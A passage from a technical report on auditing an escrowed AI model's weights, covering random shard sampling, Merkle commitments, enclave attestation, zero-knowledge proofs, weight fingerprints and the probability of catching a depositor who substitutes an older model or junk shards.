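Using a beacon value released after the depositor publishes the root prevents this, because the depositor can no longer test a root before committing to it. However, the depositor could still publish several roots for what is supposedly one deposit. If it publishes 20, and each has a 5% chance of drawing a harmless sample, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the depositor can say that the other 19 were drafts. The key holders should therefore accept only one root per deposit, and a depositor that withdraws its root after the draw should fail the audit.

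### Shards that nobody can open

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 shards are junk. A sample of 50 will contain five of them on average, and the depositor knows which ones. It might tell the auditors that a disk has failed or a key is lost. If they accept the excuse and draw replacements, the depositor can repeat it until all 50 shards are good. The auditors must therefore count a shard that nobody can open as bad, whatever the reason.

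Financial auditors follow the same rule. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), issued by IAASA, the Irish regulator of auditors, requires an auditor who cannot test a selected item, for example because the client has lost the documents, to treat it as an error. The auditor may replace an item only if the test does not apply to it, as with a properly voided cheque in a check of payment approvals. Every shard in an escrow is supposed to open, so this exception never justifies replacing one.

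The standard allows a suitable alternative test of the same item. For a shard, the auditors could fetch another copy stored in a different country, or ask other key holders for their shares. They can then check the second copy or the recovered key against the hashes in the leaf.

Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, prove that this strictness is enough for election audits that check a vote count by drawing random paper ballots. The auditors work from a list of how many ballots each container holds. If the draw sends them to the 142nd ballot in a container of only 140, they treat it as a ballot that casts as much doubt as possible on the reported result. The audit's risk of confirming a wrong result then stays within the agreed limit, without any assumptions about missing ballots that the draw did not select. *MERGE* (2024), a scheme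 for voting at remote locations, adopts this rule for ballots delayed or lost in the post. In an escrow, the auditors likewise do not need to estimate how many shards are unreadable, as long as they are strict about the ones they draw.

The election proof also requires an upper limit on the total number of ballots, such as the number of registered voters. The same requirement applies to an escrow, because a depositor that left out the last tenth of the model and published N = 9,000 would pass every draw. The auditors therefore need independent evidence of the model's size, since the depositor also wrote the table of tensors that lists the number of weights.

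A shard can fail the audit even if the depositor is honest, because hostile key holders could withhold their shares to make a sound deposit fail. The threshold allows for a few refusals. If too many key holders refuse, the audit correctly finds that the deposit would be useless in an emergency, but any penalty should fall on those who refused.

Honest depositors will sometimes have damaged disks too. IAASA lets auditors treat an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra work has made them highly certain that it does not represent the rest of the population. If the error came from damage in storage, checking all 10,000 ciphertexts, which requires no key, is enough extra work, but the auditors would have to open more shards if it came from a wrong key or false content.

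### Cut-and-choose in data trading

In a cut-and-choose protocol, one party prepares many sealed items and the other opens some of them at random. The name comes from the way two children share a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. Several protocols for selling data work this way, because sellers do not want to show their data before payment and buyers do not want to pay for worthless data.

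*PayPub*, Todd and Taaki's 2014 program for selling leaked documents, already used the order of steps that an escrow audit needs. The leaker publishes the encrypted chunks and names a future Bitcoin block. That block's hash then determines which chunks the leaker must open, and the leaker releases a separate key for each. People can then pay for the rest, and the leaker can collect the money only by revealing the keys. Todd and Taaki labelled the program an "early non-serious prototype". Their worked example also shows why repeats matter, since it takes 13 draws to get 10 different chunks when one chunk comes up three times and another twice.

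In Bitcoin Core's *zero knowledge contingent payments announcement* (2016), the developer Gregory Maxwell compared PayPub with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that encrypted data meet a stated condition without revealing the data. PayPub's sampling is simpler and works for information that only a person can judge, but it leaves some room for cheating and requires a large amount of data that the buyer can check piece by piece. The zero-knowledge proof in Maxwell's demonstration took about 20 seconds on a laptop and covered only a Sudoku solution and five SHA-256 computations.

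In *A Fair Protocol for Data Trading Based on Bitcoin Transactions*, Delgado-Segura, Pérez-Solà and colleagues (2017) calculated how often a buyer who checks a random sample would miss fraud. The seller commits to the data by sending all the encrypted chunks, and the buyer then picks some at random to inspect. If the seller has corrupted 50 of 1,000 chunks and the buyer inspects 50, the fraud goes unnoticed 7.2% of the time. If the buyer inspects 100, this falls below 0.5%. Buyers therefore want large samples, but even honest sellers have a reason to keep them small, because a buyer can leave without paying for the chunks already inspected.

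Delgado-Segura and colleagues also criticise PayPub's use of separate keys, because the keys the leaker reveals are no evidence that the others work. In their protocol, the seller encrypts each chunk under its own key but puts those keys into "digital envelopes", which a single private key opens. The buyer can check that private key against its public counterpart. An escrow could copy this by splitting the private key among the key holders, who would open only the envelopes for the sampled shards. That would show whether they have the right private key, but any of the other 9,950 envelopes might still contain the wrong shard key.

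### Valid keys, working keys and useful data

The published work closest to an escrow audit also comes from data markets. In *Towards Probabilistic Semantic Assurance in Decentralized Data Exchange*, Karapapas, Pittaras and colleagues describe a sale without a broker, in which a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) holds the buyer's money. They present a design and an informal security analysis, and leave the implementation to future work.

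The seller cuts the dataset into chunks, encrypts each chunk under its own key, and wraps each key in an envelope that has its own key pair. A manifest lists the ciphertexts, envelopes, public keys and commitments to the private keys. The seller registers an encrypted reference to the manifest with the contract, along with the public keys, the commitments and a zero-knowledge proof that it knows every private key. The buyer then pays into the contract and reveals a random seed that it committed to earlier. The contract hashes the seed with the reference and a session number to select the sample. The seller reveals the private keys for the selected chunks, and the buyer decrypts and inspects them. If the buyer approves, the seller reveals the remaining keys, and the contract checks them all before it pays the seller.

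Only the buyer contributes a random seed here, so the buyer must commit to it before seeing the encrypted reference. Otherwise, the buyer could try seeds until the sample contained the chunks it wanted. Karapapas and colleagues describe the seed as previously committed, but they do not specify that the buyer must commit before the seller registers the reference. An escrow that copied the design would have to add that requirement.

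They distinguish key validity, key applicability and semantic assurance. Key validity means that the seller knows the private keys that belong to the registered public keys. The zero-knowledge proof establishes this for every chunk without opening any of them. In an escrow, the depositor knows its own keys, but the key holders may have received bad shares. Verifiable secret sharing addresses this by having the depositor publish extra values that each key holder uses to check its own shares. These checks can cover all 10,000 keys before the first audit.

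Key applicability means that the keys decrypt the chunks on offer. A depositor could hand out valid keys but encrypt the shards under different ones, or upload random bytes. In the protocol, only the sample provides evidence of key applicability, and the same is true of weights. An audit of 50 shards directly tests 50 keys.

Semantic assurance is the buyer's evidence that the data are worth having. A correctly encrypted and delivered dataset may still be outdated, mislabelled or irrelevant, and no smart contract can detect that, so the buyer inspects the sample. Inspection can reveal a lot about medical records or photographs, but very little about model weights. Auditors could check whether the 50 million numbers in a shard have a plausible spread, which would expose random bytes, but the weights of an older model would probably pass.

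The seller's manifest contains no plaintext hashes because the buyer judges the plaintext instead. An escrow audit compares every opened shard with a plaintext hash, so any assurance about what the plaintext represents has to come from evidence outside the deposit.

Karapapas and colleagues point out two further weaknesses. A seller who decides how to cut the data may make the sample unrepresentative, which they would counter with standard cutting rules. For weights, a fixed tensor order and shard size would serve the same purpose. A dishonest buyer can also start repeated purchases, inspect different chunks each time and never approve. To deter this, they suggest non-refundable fees, bonds, reputation systems or arbitration. Auditors in an escrow could similarly dispute each result and demand a new draw, which would give them up to another 0.5% of the model each time. The escrow agreement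 should therefore fix the number of audits in advance and settle disputes by re-examining shards that the auditors have already opened.

### A single leaf in PoGO

*PoGO* (Orlicki, 2025) applies random openings to model weights. The paper proposes a blockchain on which participants called miners earn rewards by training AI models. A miner must show that its latest training steps improved a model, and the other participants check this without repeating the training.

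The miner publishes the Merkle root of the new weights, stored in 32-bit precision. Each leaf is about 10 MB and holds 2.5 million weights. The miner also publishes a full copy of the weights with 4 bits per weight. Some blocks later (ten in Orlicki's example), the blockchain produces a seed that the miner could not have predicted, and the seed selects one leaf. The miner reveals that leaf and its path to the root. The verifiers check the path and whether the 32-bit weights agree with the 4-bit copy, allowing for rounding.

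A miner gains nothing by refusing to reveal the leaf. Verifiers vote against an update when data is missing, and the update needs positive votes from holders of at least two thirds of the staked money. If it doesn't get them, the miner loses part of its own stake.

Orlicki concedes that checking one leaf is unlikely to catch a sophisticated forgery unless the miner has cheated across many of the weights. GPT-3, the paper's example, has 175 billion weights, which take up 700 GB in 32-bit precision and make about 70,000 leaves. If 1% of those leaves are false, checking one at random exposes the fraud 1% of the time. Orlicki suggests that the protocol could require several leaves, and expects repeated cheating to be caught eventually. That expectation makes some sense for a miner who has to pass the check at every update, but an escrow might be audited only a few times a year.

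The comparison is also loose, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and many different 32-bit weights round to the same one. A miner could even convert the public 4-bit copy back into 32-bit numbers, and every leaf would match.

PoGO therefore relies heavily on another check, in which the verifiers run the 4-bit copy on randomly chosen data to see whether it makes smaller errors than its predecessor. This provides evidence about the model's quality, which a comparison with a Merkle root cannot do. The developer of a secret model cannot offer the same check, because a 4-bit copy is usually good enough to use in place of the original.

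## A match with the commitment and a match with the real model

A match with the Merkle root shows that an opened shard is part of what the depositor committed to, but not that it comes from the reference model. Any scheme for checking a computation has this gap. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two sides must first agree on a "ground truth", meaning the function that one of them is supposed to compute. In an escrow, they must agree on a particular set of weights, which only the developer has seen.

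### An honest deposit of the wrong model

A developer serves its users a new model but deposits the previous year's model in escrow. Both have 500 billion weights and the same architecture, and the developer otherwise follows the rules. The auditors draw 50 shards, and all 50 match the commitment. A year later they draw another 50, and those match too.

None of the shards in this deposit holds the reference model's weights, yet the audit would pass even if the auditors opened all 10,000. Sampling only detects differences between the deposit and the commitment, and this deposit matches the commitment exactly.

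The developer has a motive to deposit last year's model instead of the current one, because a leak of the old model would harm it much less. The states that rely on the deposit might not notice immediately, even in an emergency, because the old model would run and give sensible answers. A model that the developer had deliberately weakened would pass in the same way, as would a copy saved halfway through training that an engineer uploaded by mistake.

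Auditors therefore need evidence from outside the deposit. The live service can attest to the root, if its chips are trustworthy. The developer can prove that the committed weights came from a particular training run or produced particular answers, if cryptographic proofs are practical for a model of that size. Someone can also run the escrowed copy and compare it with the live service, if both sides trust the facility where the comparison is done.

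### Attestation by the live service

A secure enclave can certify which program it started with, but a server normally loads the weights from disk after that. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in enclaves, addresses this with a tool called Modelwrap, which builds a hash tree over the weights and configuration in 4-kilobyte blocks. The root goes into the start-up settings, which the chip measures and signs. The operating system then checks every block it reads against the root and returns an error if a single bit is wrong. Users' software can verify the certificate with each request.

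According to Tinfoil, the Merkle tree adds about 0.8% to the storage, and preparing the 554-gigabyte Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer, but the model runs at full speed once its weights are in the GPUs' memory.

Anyone can download an open model and recompute its root, but users of a secret model learn only that they get the same one every time. This is nearly enough for an escrow, because the states relying on the deposit mainly want to know that the escrowed copy is the model they use every day.

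Modelwrap's root would not equal the escrow's root, however, because the escrow's leaves contain larger pieces and also cover the ciphertexts and keys. The enclave could rebuild the escrow's tree from the served weights while it loads the model. It would need the salts from the developer and the ciphertext and key hashes stored next to the shards. If the rebuilt root equals the published one, the chip would sign a statement that they match. At the speed Meiklejohn and colleagues measured, rebuilding the tree would add perhaps a quarter of an hour to the start-up for 1 TB. The check would cover every shard and disclose no weights, provided the developer deposited the exact bytes it serves.

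Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a similar check for states that want to evaluate each other's models. A protected processor hashes the code and weights during the evaluation and again in deployment, then signs both hashes so that an inspector can compare them. To check training as well, a verifier would re-run part of it and compare the weights at the end. Scher and Thiergart consider the problem solved in principle and expect development to take one to four years.

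Scher and Thiergart's main doubt is about the hardware. The developer owns the chips, and anyone who extracts a chip's private key can sign any root. They note that NVIDIA did not design its enclaves to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state. When they wrote, these enclaves also worked on only one GPU at a time. That limit seems to be disappearing, because Tinfoil's test with Kimi K2 involved far more data than one GPU can hold.

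Even with perfect chips, a certificate covers only the server that issued it. A developer could run the old model on one attested server for the auditors and the new model everywhere else. Anchuri and colleagues discuss this kind of substitution under the name "fairwashing". The best defence is probably for the dependent state's own software to demand the certificate at every connection and refuse to use a server without it, so that the state relies only on the attested model.

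### Proofs about training

Zero-knowledge proofs could let auditors rely on mathematics instead of trusting chips. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduced ZkAudit, a two-stage protocol. First, the developer publishes commitments to its training data and finished weights, with proofs that training on this data produced these weights. Later, anyone can propose a function of the data or weights. The developer computes it privately and publishes the result with a proof that it used the committed weights. For an escrow, the function could be the model's answers to a list of questions.

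Waiwitlikhit and colleagues demonstrated ZkAudit on small image classifiers and recommender systems, where an audit cost as little as $108 for the classifiers and $10 for the recommenders. ZkAudit hides the weights but reveals the architecture, and it does not protect against tampered training data.

A proof of training would rule out random bytes, but would not by itself rule out last year's model, which also came from a genuine training run. To tell the two generations apart, auditors would also need to know when the run took place or how much computing it used.

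A plan from June 2026 could supply both. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose the following procedure:

1. Before training, the developer publishes the Merkle roots of its data and initial weights, and a hash of a secret description of the architecture.
2. During training, its GPUs hash selected intermediate results at every step, and the developer publishes these hashes as a chain.
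3. Devices belonging to the auditor sit on the network between the servers and hash the traffic, so that the developer cannot invent a run afterwards.
4. The auditor picks steps at random. The developer repeats the calculation from stored weights and proves that a random selection of the numbers agrees with the published hashes.

Each proof can also include a running total of the computing used. The chain ends with the root of the finished weights. The escrow's tree uses a different hash function, so the developer would then have to prove that both trees contain the same numbers.

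This is a blueprint with thirteen open problems. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months and that training would cost 2–10% more. They consider the riskiest step to be proving backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight should change, at a useful scale. The plan also leaves out mixture-of-experts models and the reinforcement learning that follows the main training. Leading models increasingly depend on both, so for now the chain would not reach the weights that a developer serves.

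### Proofs about single answers

A proof can also link the root directly to the live service by showing that the committed weights produced an answer some user received. The auditors should choose which answers to check after the service has given them, so that the developer can't prepare special ones.

Full proofs of this kind are very slow. The zkLLM system takes about 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and a model normally needs one pass for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer.

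Anchuri and colleagues cut the time needed from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small part of the calculation. The server commits to all the intermediate values in a hash tree. The client picks a random output value and checks that it follows from the values and weights that feed into it. It then repeats this for one of those values, and so on back to the input. In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, the check exposed models that behaved very differently from the right one. The formal guarantee covers only such models, so a recent predecessor of the right model might pass. The check also shows the client some of the weights along the path, so the developer of a secret model would have to add another layer of cryptography to hide them.

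CommitLLM, a protocol from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass, also has the server commit first and answer audits later. It slows the service by 12–14%, and a client can check an answer from Llama 70B on an ordinary processor in 1.3 milliseconds per token. But CommitLLM is for models with open weights, so an escrow would have to run the checker in a sealed environment.

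### Running the escrowed copy

The most direct test is to run the deposited model and compare its answers with the live service's. The key holders release all the keys inside a sealed facility, where a computer decrypts the model, checks all 10,000 shards against the root and answers the auditors' questions. The auditors send the same questions to the live service through ordinary customer accounts. This would also show that the key holders can open the whole deposit. However, both sides have to trust the facility not to leak the weights, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard for rival states.

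*Hawkeye* (2026), a study of how to reproduce GPU calculations, explains that the same model can give different outputs on different GPUs, even with the same input and random seed. This makes the answers harder to compare. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in another order can change the last digits. Occasionally this changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then differs too. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers, although the model always chose the most likely token.

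With enough help from the developer, the auditors can get an exact match anyway. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs agree to the last bit if they use the same type of chip, weights, division of work among the chips, software versions and batch size (how many requests the chips process together). The exceptions were a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Several mixture-of-experts models gave identical results, and only Kimi-K2-Thinking did not, because of a routine that unpacks its 4-bit weights. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced every bit of a GPU's calculation for a small model, so the facility may not need the same chips. The developer would have to record one extra number at each step, the batch size. Last year's model would have practically no chance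 of passing such a test.

If the developer will share only the random seeds, the method of Karvonen and colleagues is a good alternative. Instead of generating its own answer, the facility feeds the live service's answer into the escrowed copy and calculates which token the copy would have chosen at each position, given the preceding tokens in that answer. A different choice at one position therefore doesn't affect later positions. The seed determines the random numbers that the program adds to the tokens' scores before it picks the highest, so honest parties' choices differ only when two tokens are nearly tied. More than 98% of tokens matched between honest parties. The method could distinguish a model from its 4-bit copy almost perfectly after 300 tokens, and an older release should usually differ from the model more than a 4-bit copy does. Auditors don't need the seeds if the service lets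 them turn off random sampling.

Text alone is the weakest evidence. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, scored each answer by how improbable it is under the model the provider claims to run, which here would be the escrowed copy. They looked for providers that secretly send 5–25% of requests to a cheaper model. The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. When it answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution 33% of the time with short answers and 69% with long ones. When the substitute ran on its developer's own platform, the detection rate for long answers never exceeded 7%, even with more requests or a larger share of them substituted.

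If the deposit is false, all the live answers would come from a model other than the escrowed one, which ought to be easier to spot. But Mei and colleagues did not test this case, and their method first corrects for any shift that affects all the answers together, which might remove part of the evidence. Honest providers can also fail the test. When one added its own hidden instructions to each request, the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The facility should therefore know any such instructions, and auditors should insist on seeds or on switching off random sampling.

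### Which shards a test run reaches

An ordinary (dense) model uses nearly all its weights to produce every token. The main exception is the table that holds a row of numbers for each possible input token, because the program reads only the rows for tokens in the text. A test run of a dense model therefore uses almost every shard within seconds, although a few wrong numbers may change the output too little for a statistical comparison to detect.

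A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into separate blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion, or roughly 3%, for each token. Different tokens go to different experts, so a long test uses far more of the weights, but it may miss any experts that specialise in rare material.

For example, a model with 500 billion weights might have 60 layers of 256 experts each. Each of its 15,360 experts would have at most 33 million weights, which is less than one shard. If the router picked 8 experts per layer evenly, a test of 1,000 tokens would almost certainly use them all. But an expert that the router picks for only one token in 100,000 has a 90% chance of going unused in a test of 10,000 tokens, in which case its shard could contain junk in its place, match the root and still pass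 the test.

Inside the facility, auditors can record which experts have been active and keep testing with unusual languages, old programming languages or specialist texts until every expert has been active. They could also override the router and force each expert to run, but then the live service would have no matching answer to compare. Attestation avoids this problem because the enclave hashes every expert, including unused ones.

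### What a decrypted shard shows by itself

If none of this is possible, the auditors can examine only the opened shards. They can at least recognise random bytes. In the bfloat16 format, one in 256 random patterns represents infinity or NaN (not a number), so a random shard of 50 million values would contain about 195,000 of these. About half the values would be larger than 1, ignoring sign. Real weights are mostly close to zero, and a working model contains neither infinities nor NaNs.

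Researchers have developed finer tests, called weight fingerprints, mainly to detect copied models. The 2025 paper *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* measures the spread of the weights in each layer's attention matrices and compares the resulting curves between models. An anonymous group used this method to claim in July 2025 that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which Huawei denied. The two models' curves had a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated models typically reach 0.3 to 0.7.

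Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, combine this with other measures and need only 100–300 MB of a 15 GB model, sampled from across the file. Their tool identified the correct parent for all 13 models and gave no false positives in 107 comparisons with incorrect parents. It could expose a depositor who had put someone else's open model in escrow, because auditors can download the open models they suspect and compare them with the escrowed one.

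An older model from the same developer can be harder to tell from the real one. Bin Adil and Aamir describe a retrained model whose weights were so close to its parent's (a similarity score of 0.9998 out of 1) that the tool took it for a converted copy. The tool can also fail to decide between two versions of the same parent. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) reports a method that separates close relatives better. In tests on more than 110 pairs of models, it distinguished unrelated models, different sizes from one series, and models with a common base. Comparing the directions in which the matrices act also revealed differences in later training. But all such methods need a reference to compare with, and the auditors of a secret model don't have one.

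The developer could publish the fingerprint of its live model as a reference, since a curve with one value per layer reveals very little. But a dishonest depositor could then make up weights that match it. Shuffling the real weights within each matrix ruins the model but leaves their spread unchanged. Fresh random numbers with the right spread match almost as closely. Chen and colleagues base their coarser test on the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For a matrix of 50 million such random numbers, that value would typically fall within about 0.01% of the target.

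Some fingerprints use a matrix's singular values, which describe how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. These fingerprints are harder to match by accident but no harder to forge deliberately, because the depositor can keep the real singular values and replace the directions with random ones. The resulting matrix has the right fingerprint but produces meaningless outputs.

Fingerprints are vulnerable to this because their designers meant them to catch thieves. A thief who hides where a model came from has to keep it working, which limits how much the thief can change. A dishonest depositor doesn't have this constraint, because the worthless numbers only have to resemble a particular model. Fingerprints have a mixed record even against thieves. *SELF* (2025), which proposes a fingerprint based on singular values, notes that earlier tests of this type often fail when somebody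 manipulates the weights, or raise many false alarms. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) argues that researchers have rarely tested fingerprints systematically against malicious opponents.

Comparing individual weights with the real ones would expose all these forgeries, but anyone able to do that would already have the real model and could hash it instead.

### Tokenizer, settings, code and updates

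A hash tree over the weights alone leaves out several things the model needs, including the tokenizer and the configuration. If two entries in the tokenizer are swapped, the model reads one word as another. The configuration lists settings such as the number of experts per token, and a wrong value can make good weights perform badly. Even if the tokenizer and configuration have their own shards, a random sample of 50 will usually miss them. Auditors should therefore open these shards every time, or rely on a test run if the developer wants to keep the architecture secret.

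The program that runs the model matters just as much. Karvonen and colleagues report that when several companies offered Kimi K2, some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how they called outside tools. Anthropic once had a bug that kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens. For weeks, some users got Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. Checking the weights would not have found that fault. A useful deposit therefore includes the exact versions of the serving software and any special routines for the developer's chips. Someone should also try to start the model from the deposited files alone.

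Finally, a root covers only one version of a model, and a developer may retrain or compress the live model a week after depositing it. Scher and Thiergart observe that developers often alter a model between outside testing and release. They suggest tamper-proof version records, which could show that one model was made by slightly changing another. With attestation, users can see when the live model stops matching the deposit, and the escrow agreement could then give the developer a month to deposit the new version.

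## How likely a random sample is to catch bad shards

An audit's chance of exposing a bad deposit depends mainly on how many shards are bad. The calculation below assumes that the depositor could not predict which shards would be drawn and that the auditors recognise every bad shard they open.

### Counting the samples that miss

Suppose d of the N shards are bad and the auditors draw n different shards. Let C(N, n) be the number of ways to choose n things out of N. The auditors are equally likely to draw any of these C(N, n) samples. A sample misses all the bad shards if it comes entirely from the N − d good ones, and there are C(N − d, n) samples like that. The detection probability is therefore

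P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n).

For example, if 2 of 10 shards are bad and the auditors open 3, there are 120 possible samples, and 56 of them contain only good shards. The detection probability is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

There is also an approximation that works on a pocket calculator. Any given bad shard escapes the draw with probability 1 − n/N. If the bad shards escaped independently of each other, all d of them would escape with probability (1 − n/N)^d, which gives

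P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^d.

The chances of missing each bad shard are not quite independent. If one bad shard is missed, the n places in the sample go to the other N − 1 shards, so each of those is slightly more likely to be drawn. The approximation therefore slightly understates the chance of catching at least one bad shard, giving 51% in the example with 10 shards. With 10,000 shards and 100 or fewer bad ones, the difference is negligible.

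An audit that samples 460 of 10,000 shards misses any given bad shard with probability 0.954. If 100 shards are bad, it misses all of them with probability 0.954^100, or about 0.9%, so it catches the depositor 99% of the time. If 10 are bad, it catches the depositor 38% of the time, and if one is bad, 4.6% of the time.

| Bad shards out of 10,000 | Caught by a sample of 50 | Caught by a sample of 460 | Sample needed for 95% | Sample needed for 99% |
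|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.5% | practically 100% | 29 | 44 |
| 100 | 40% | 99% | about 295 | about 450 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 38% | about 2,590 | about 3,690 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 4.6% | 9,500 | 9,900 |

As a rule of thumb, a sample has a 95% chance of catching at least one bad shard if it would contain three on average. With d bad shards among N, that means sampling n = 3N/d shards. When N is 10,000, the rule gives 300 for 100 bad shards, which is close to the exact figure, and 3,000 for 10 bad shards, which is somewhat more than needed.

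Liu and Tsai work through the same calculation for an attacker who alters a quantized model with 7 billion weights, divided into about 27 million blocks of 256. If the attacker has changed 100 blocks, a checker who opens 810,000 blocks, or 3% of the model, has at least a 95% chance of finding a changed one. Liu and Tsai conclude that spot checks are weakest against sparse tampering, the kind that matters most, and they prefer to repeat the whole conversion. The auditors of an escrow cannot repeat the conversion without the original weights.

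### A single bad shard

With one bad shard (d = 1), the formula reduces to P = n/N, which is also the share of the model disclosed in one audit. To be 95% sure of catching that shard, the auditors would have to read 95% of the model.

Repeating the audit does not reduce how much of the weights the auditors must see. With a new random sample of 460 shards each time, they need 64 audits to reach a 95% chance of detection, and by then they would again have seen about 95% of the weights. If they skip shards they have already opened, they need fewer audits but see just as much.

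Better checks on each opened shard would not help either. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divide a run of a 70-billion-weight model into 163 chunks and prove five of them correct. They always include two particular chunks and draw the other three at random from the remaining 161, so a single invalid chunk among those 161 has a 1.9% chance of being drawn. They point out that a stronger proof for each chunk leaves this chance unchanged. They calculate that it would take 37 independent audits of the same fault to have a 50% chance of detecting it, and 160 to have a 95% chance.

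### The 460 blocks of provable data possession

The sample of 460 comes from research on cloud storage. In *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007) consider a client who has stored a file on someone else's server and may have deleted the local copy. The storage company might delete data that nobody reads so it can sell the space again, or hide an accidental loss to protect its reputation. The client wants to check that the file still exists without downloading it.

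Before uploading the file, the client uses a secret key to compute a tag for each block and stores the tags with the file. To run a check, the client names random blocks. The server combines these blocks and their tags into one short proof, which the client can verify without having the blocks. The request and the proof are each slightly over a kilobit long.

*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, the longer journal version by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, gives the example of a file with 10,000 blocks. If the server has corrupted 1% of them, requesting 460 random blocks exposes this more than 99% of the time. The exact formula gives 448. The figure of 460 is roughly what one gets by treating every draw as an independent 1% chance of hitting a bad block.

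Sampling saves time in cloud storage. In one experiment, checking a 64 MB file took about 0.4 seconds with sampling and 1.8 seconds without. The client can repeat the check as often as it likes, or check every block, because the file is its own and needn't be kept secret from it. In an escrow, the keyless storage check covers every shard, so the auditors need a sample only for decryption. Each extra shard decrypted reduces the depositor's secrecy, so auditors can't make up for a small sample by drawing repeatedly.

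Ateniese and colleagues also acknowledge that spot checks do not give enough assurance when the server corrupts very little data, such as one block. So they add redundant data that lets the client repair small losses.

### Large and small shards

The total number of shards hardly affects the chance of catching a bad one if the number of bad shards and the sampled fraction stay the same. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the probability of finding at least one of 10 bad items when auditors check a tenth of all items. It is 67.0% for 100 items, 65.3% for 1,000 and 65.1% for 10,000.

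*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes spot checks for companies that fine-tune and run models for their clients, gives an example in which 100 of 1,000 blocks are bad and the client checks 10. The detection probability is about 65%, which matches the middle figure above, where 100 items are checked and 10 are bad, because swapping n and d doesn't change the result of the formula.

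If the fraction of bad shards is fixed instead, the sample size in shards hardly depends on N, and smaller shards disclose much less. Suppose a depositor fills 1% of a 1 TB deposit with junk, in whole shards:

| Shard size | Number of shards | Sample for 95% detection | Disclosed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 1,000 | about 260 | 26% |
| 100 MB | 10,000 | about 295 | 3% |
| 10 MB | 100,000 | about 300 | 0.3% |
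| 1 MB | 1,000,000 | about 300 | 0.03% |

If only one weight has been altered, however, the share of the model disclosed (the last column) is also the probability of detection. Opening about 300 shards catches the change 3% of the time with 100 MB shards, but only 0.03% of the time with 1 MB shards. To reach 3% with 1 MB shards, the auditors would have to open about 30,000 of them, which again discloses 3% of the model.

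Smaller shards therefore help only against damage that covers a long stretch of the file. For example, if a depositor replaces 100 continuous MB with junk, this might be a single bad shard out of 10,000, and a 4.6% sample catches it 4.6% of the time. With 1 MB shards, the same junk fills about 100 shards, and a 4.6% sample catches it 99% of the time. A depositor who knows the shard size can instead alter a few scattered numbers, if that does enough harm.

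Smaller shards also require more keys. With 1 MB shards there are a million keys, and each key holder has to store 32 MB of shares, which is easy. With 4 KB shards, the shares would take up 8 GB. A reasonable shard size might be 1 to 10 MB, unless the small fragments turn out to reveal more than a few large shards would.

### What "99%" means

If at least 100 of the 10,000 shards are bad, a random sample of 460 has at least a 99% chance of including a bad one. This does not mean that a deposit is 99% likely to be sound if its sample is clean.

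To work out how likely the deposit is to be sound, the auditors also need to estimate how likely the depositor was to cheat, before seeing the audit result. Suppose they put this at 10% and believe that a cheating depositor would have spoiled 100 shards. Out of 1,000 depositors, the 900 honest ones would pass, and so would about one of the 100 cheats. The probability that a depositor who passes has cheated is therefore about 1 in 901, or 0.1%.

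If each of the 100 cheats spoiled only one shard, about 95 would pass. The probability of cheating after a clean sample is then 95.4 / (900 + 95.4), or 9.6%, compared with 10% before the audit. The auditors have learned almost nothing from seeing 4.6% of the model.

Auditors usually won't know how many shards a cheating depositor would spoil. If they think nine in ten cheaters would spoil 100 shards and the rest would spoil one, a clean sample lowers the probability of cheating from 10% to about 1.1%. But 92% of that remaining probability comes from depositors who spoil only one shard. The 90:10 split is also doubtful, since a depositor who knows the sample size has an incentive to spoil as few shards as possible. The strong result for 100 bad shards applies mostly to careless depositors and honest mistakes, such as a fault in the encryption program that affects one shard in every hundred.

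A low detection probability P can still deter cheating if the penalty is high enough. *Trusting What You Cannot See* argues that the permanent loss of trust after a single detection is a powerful deterrent. A depositor that cares only about its expected gain will cheat if (1 − P) times the gain from succeeding exceeds P times the loss from being caught. At P = 4.6%, the loss would have to be about 21 times the gain to deter it. A loss that large may be realistic for a company whose business depends on foreign customers, but it is less plausible for a developer whose own government has ordered it to weaken the deposit.

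### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample size

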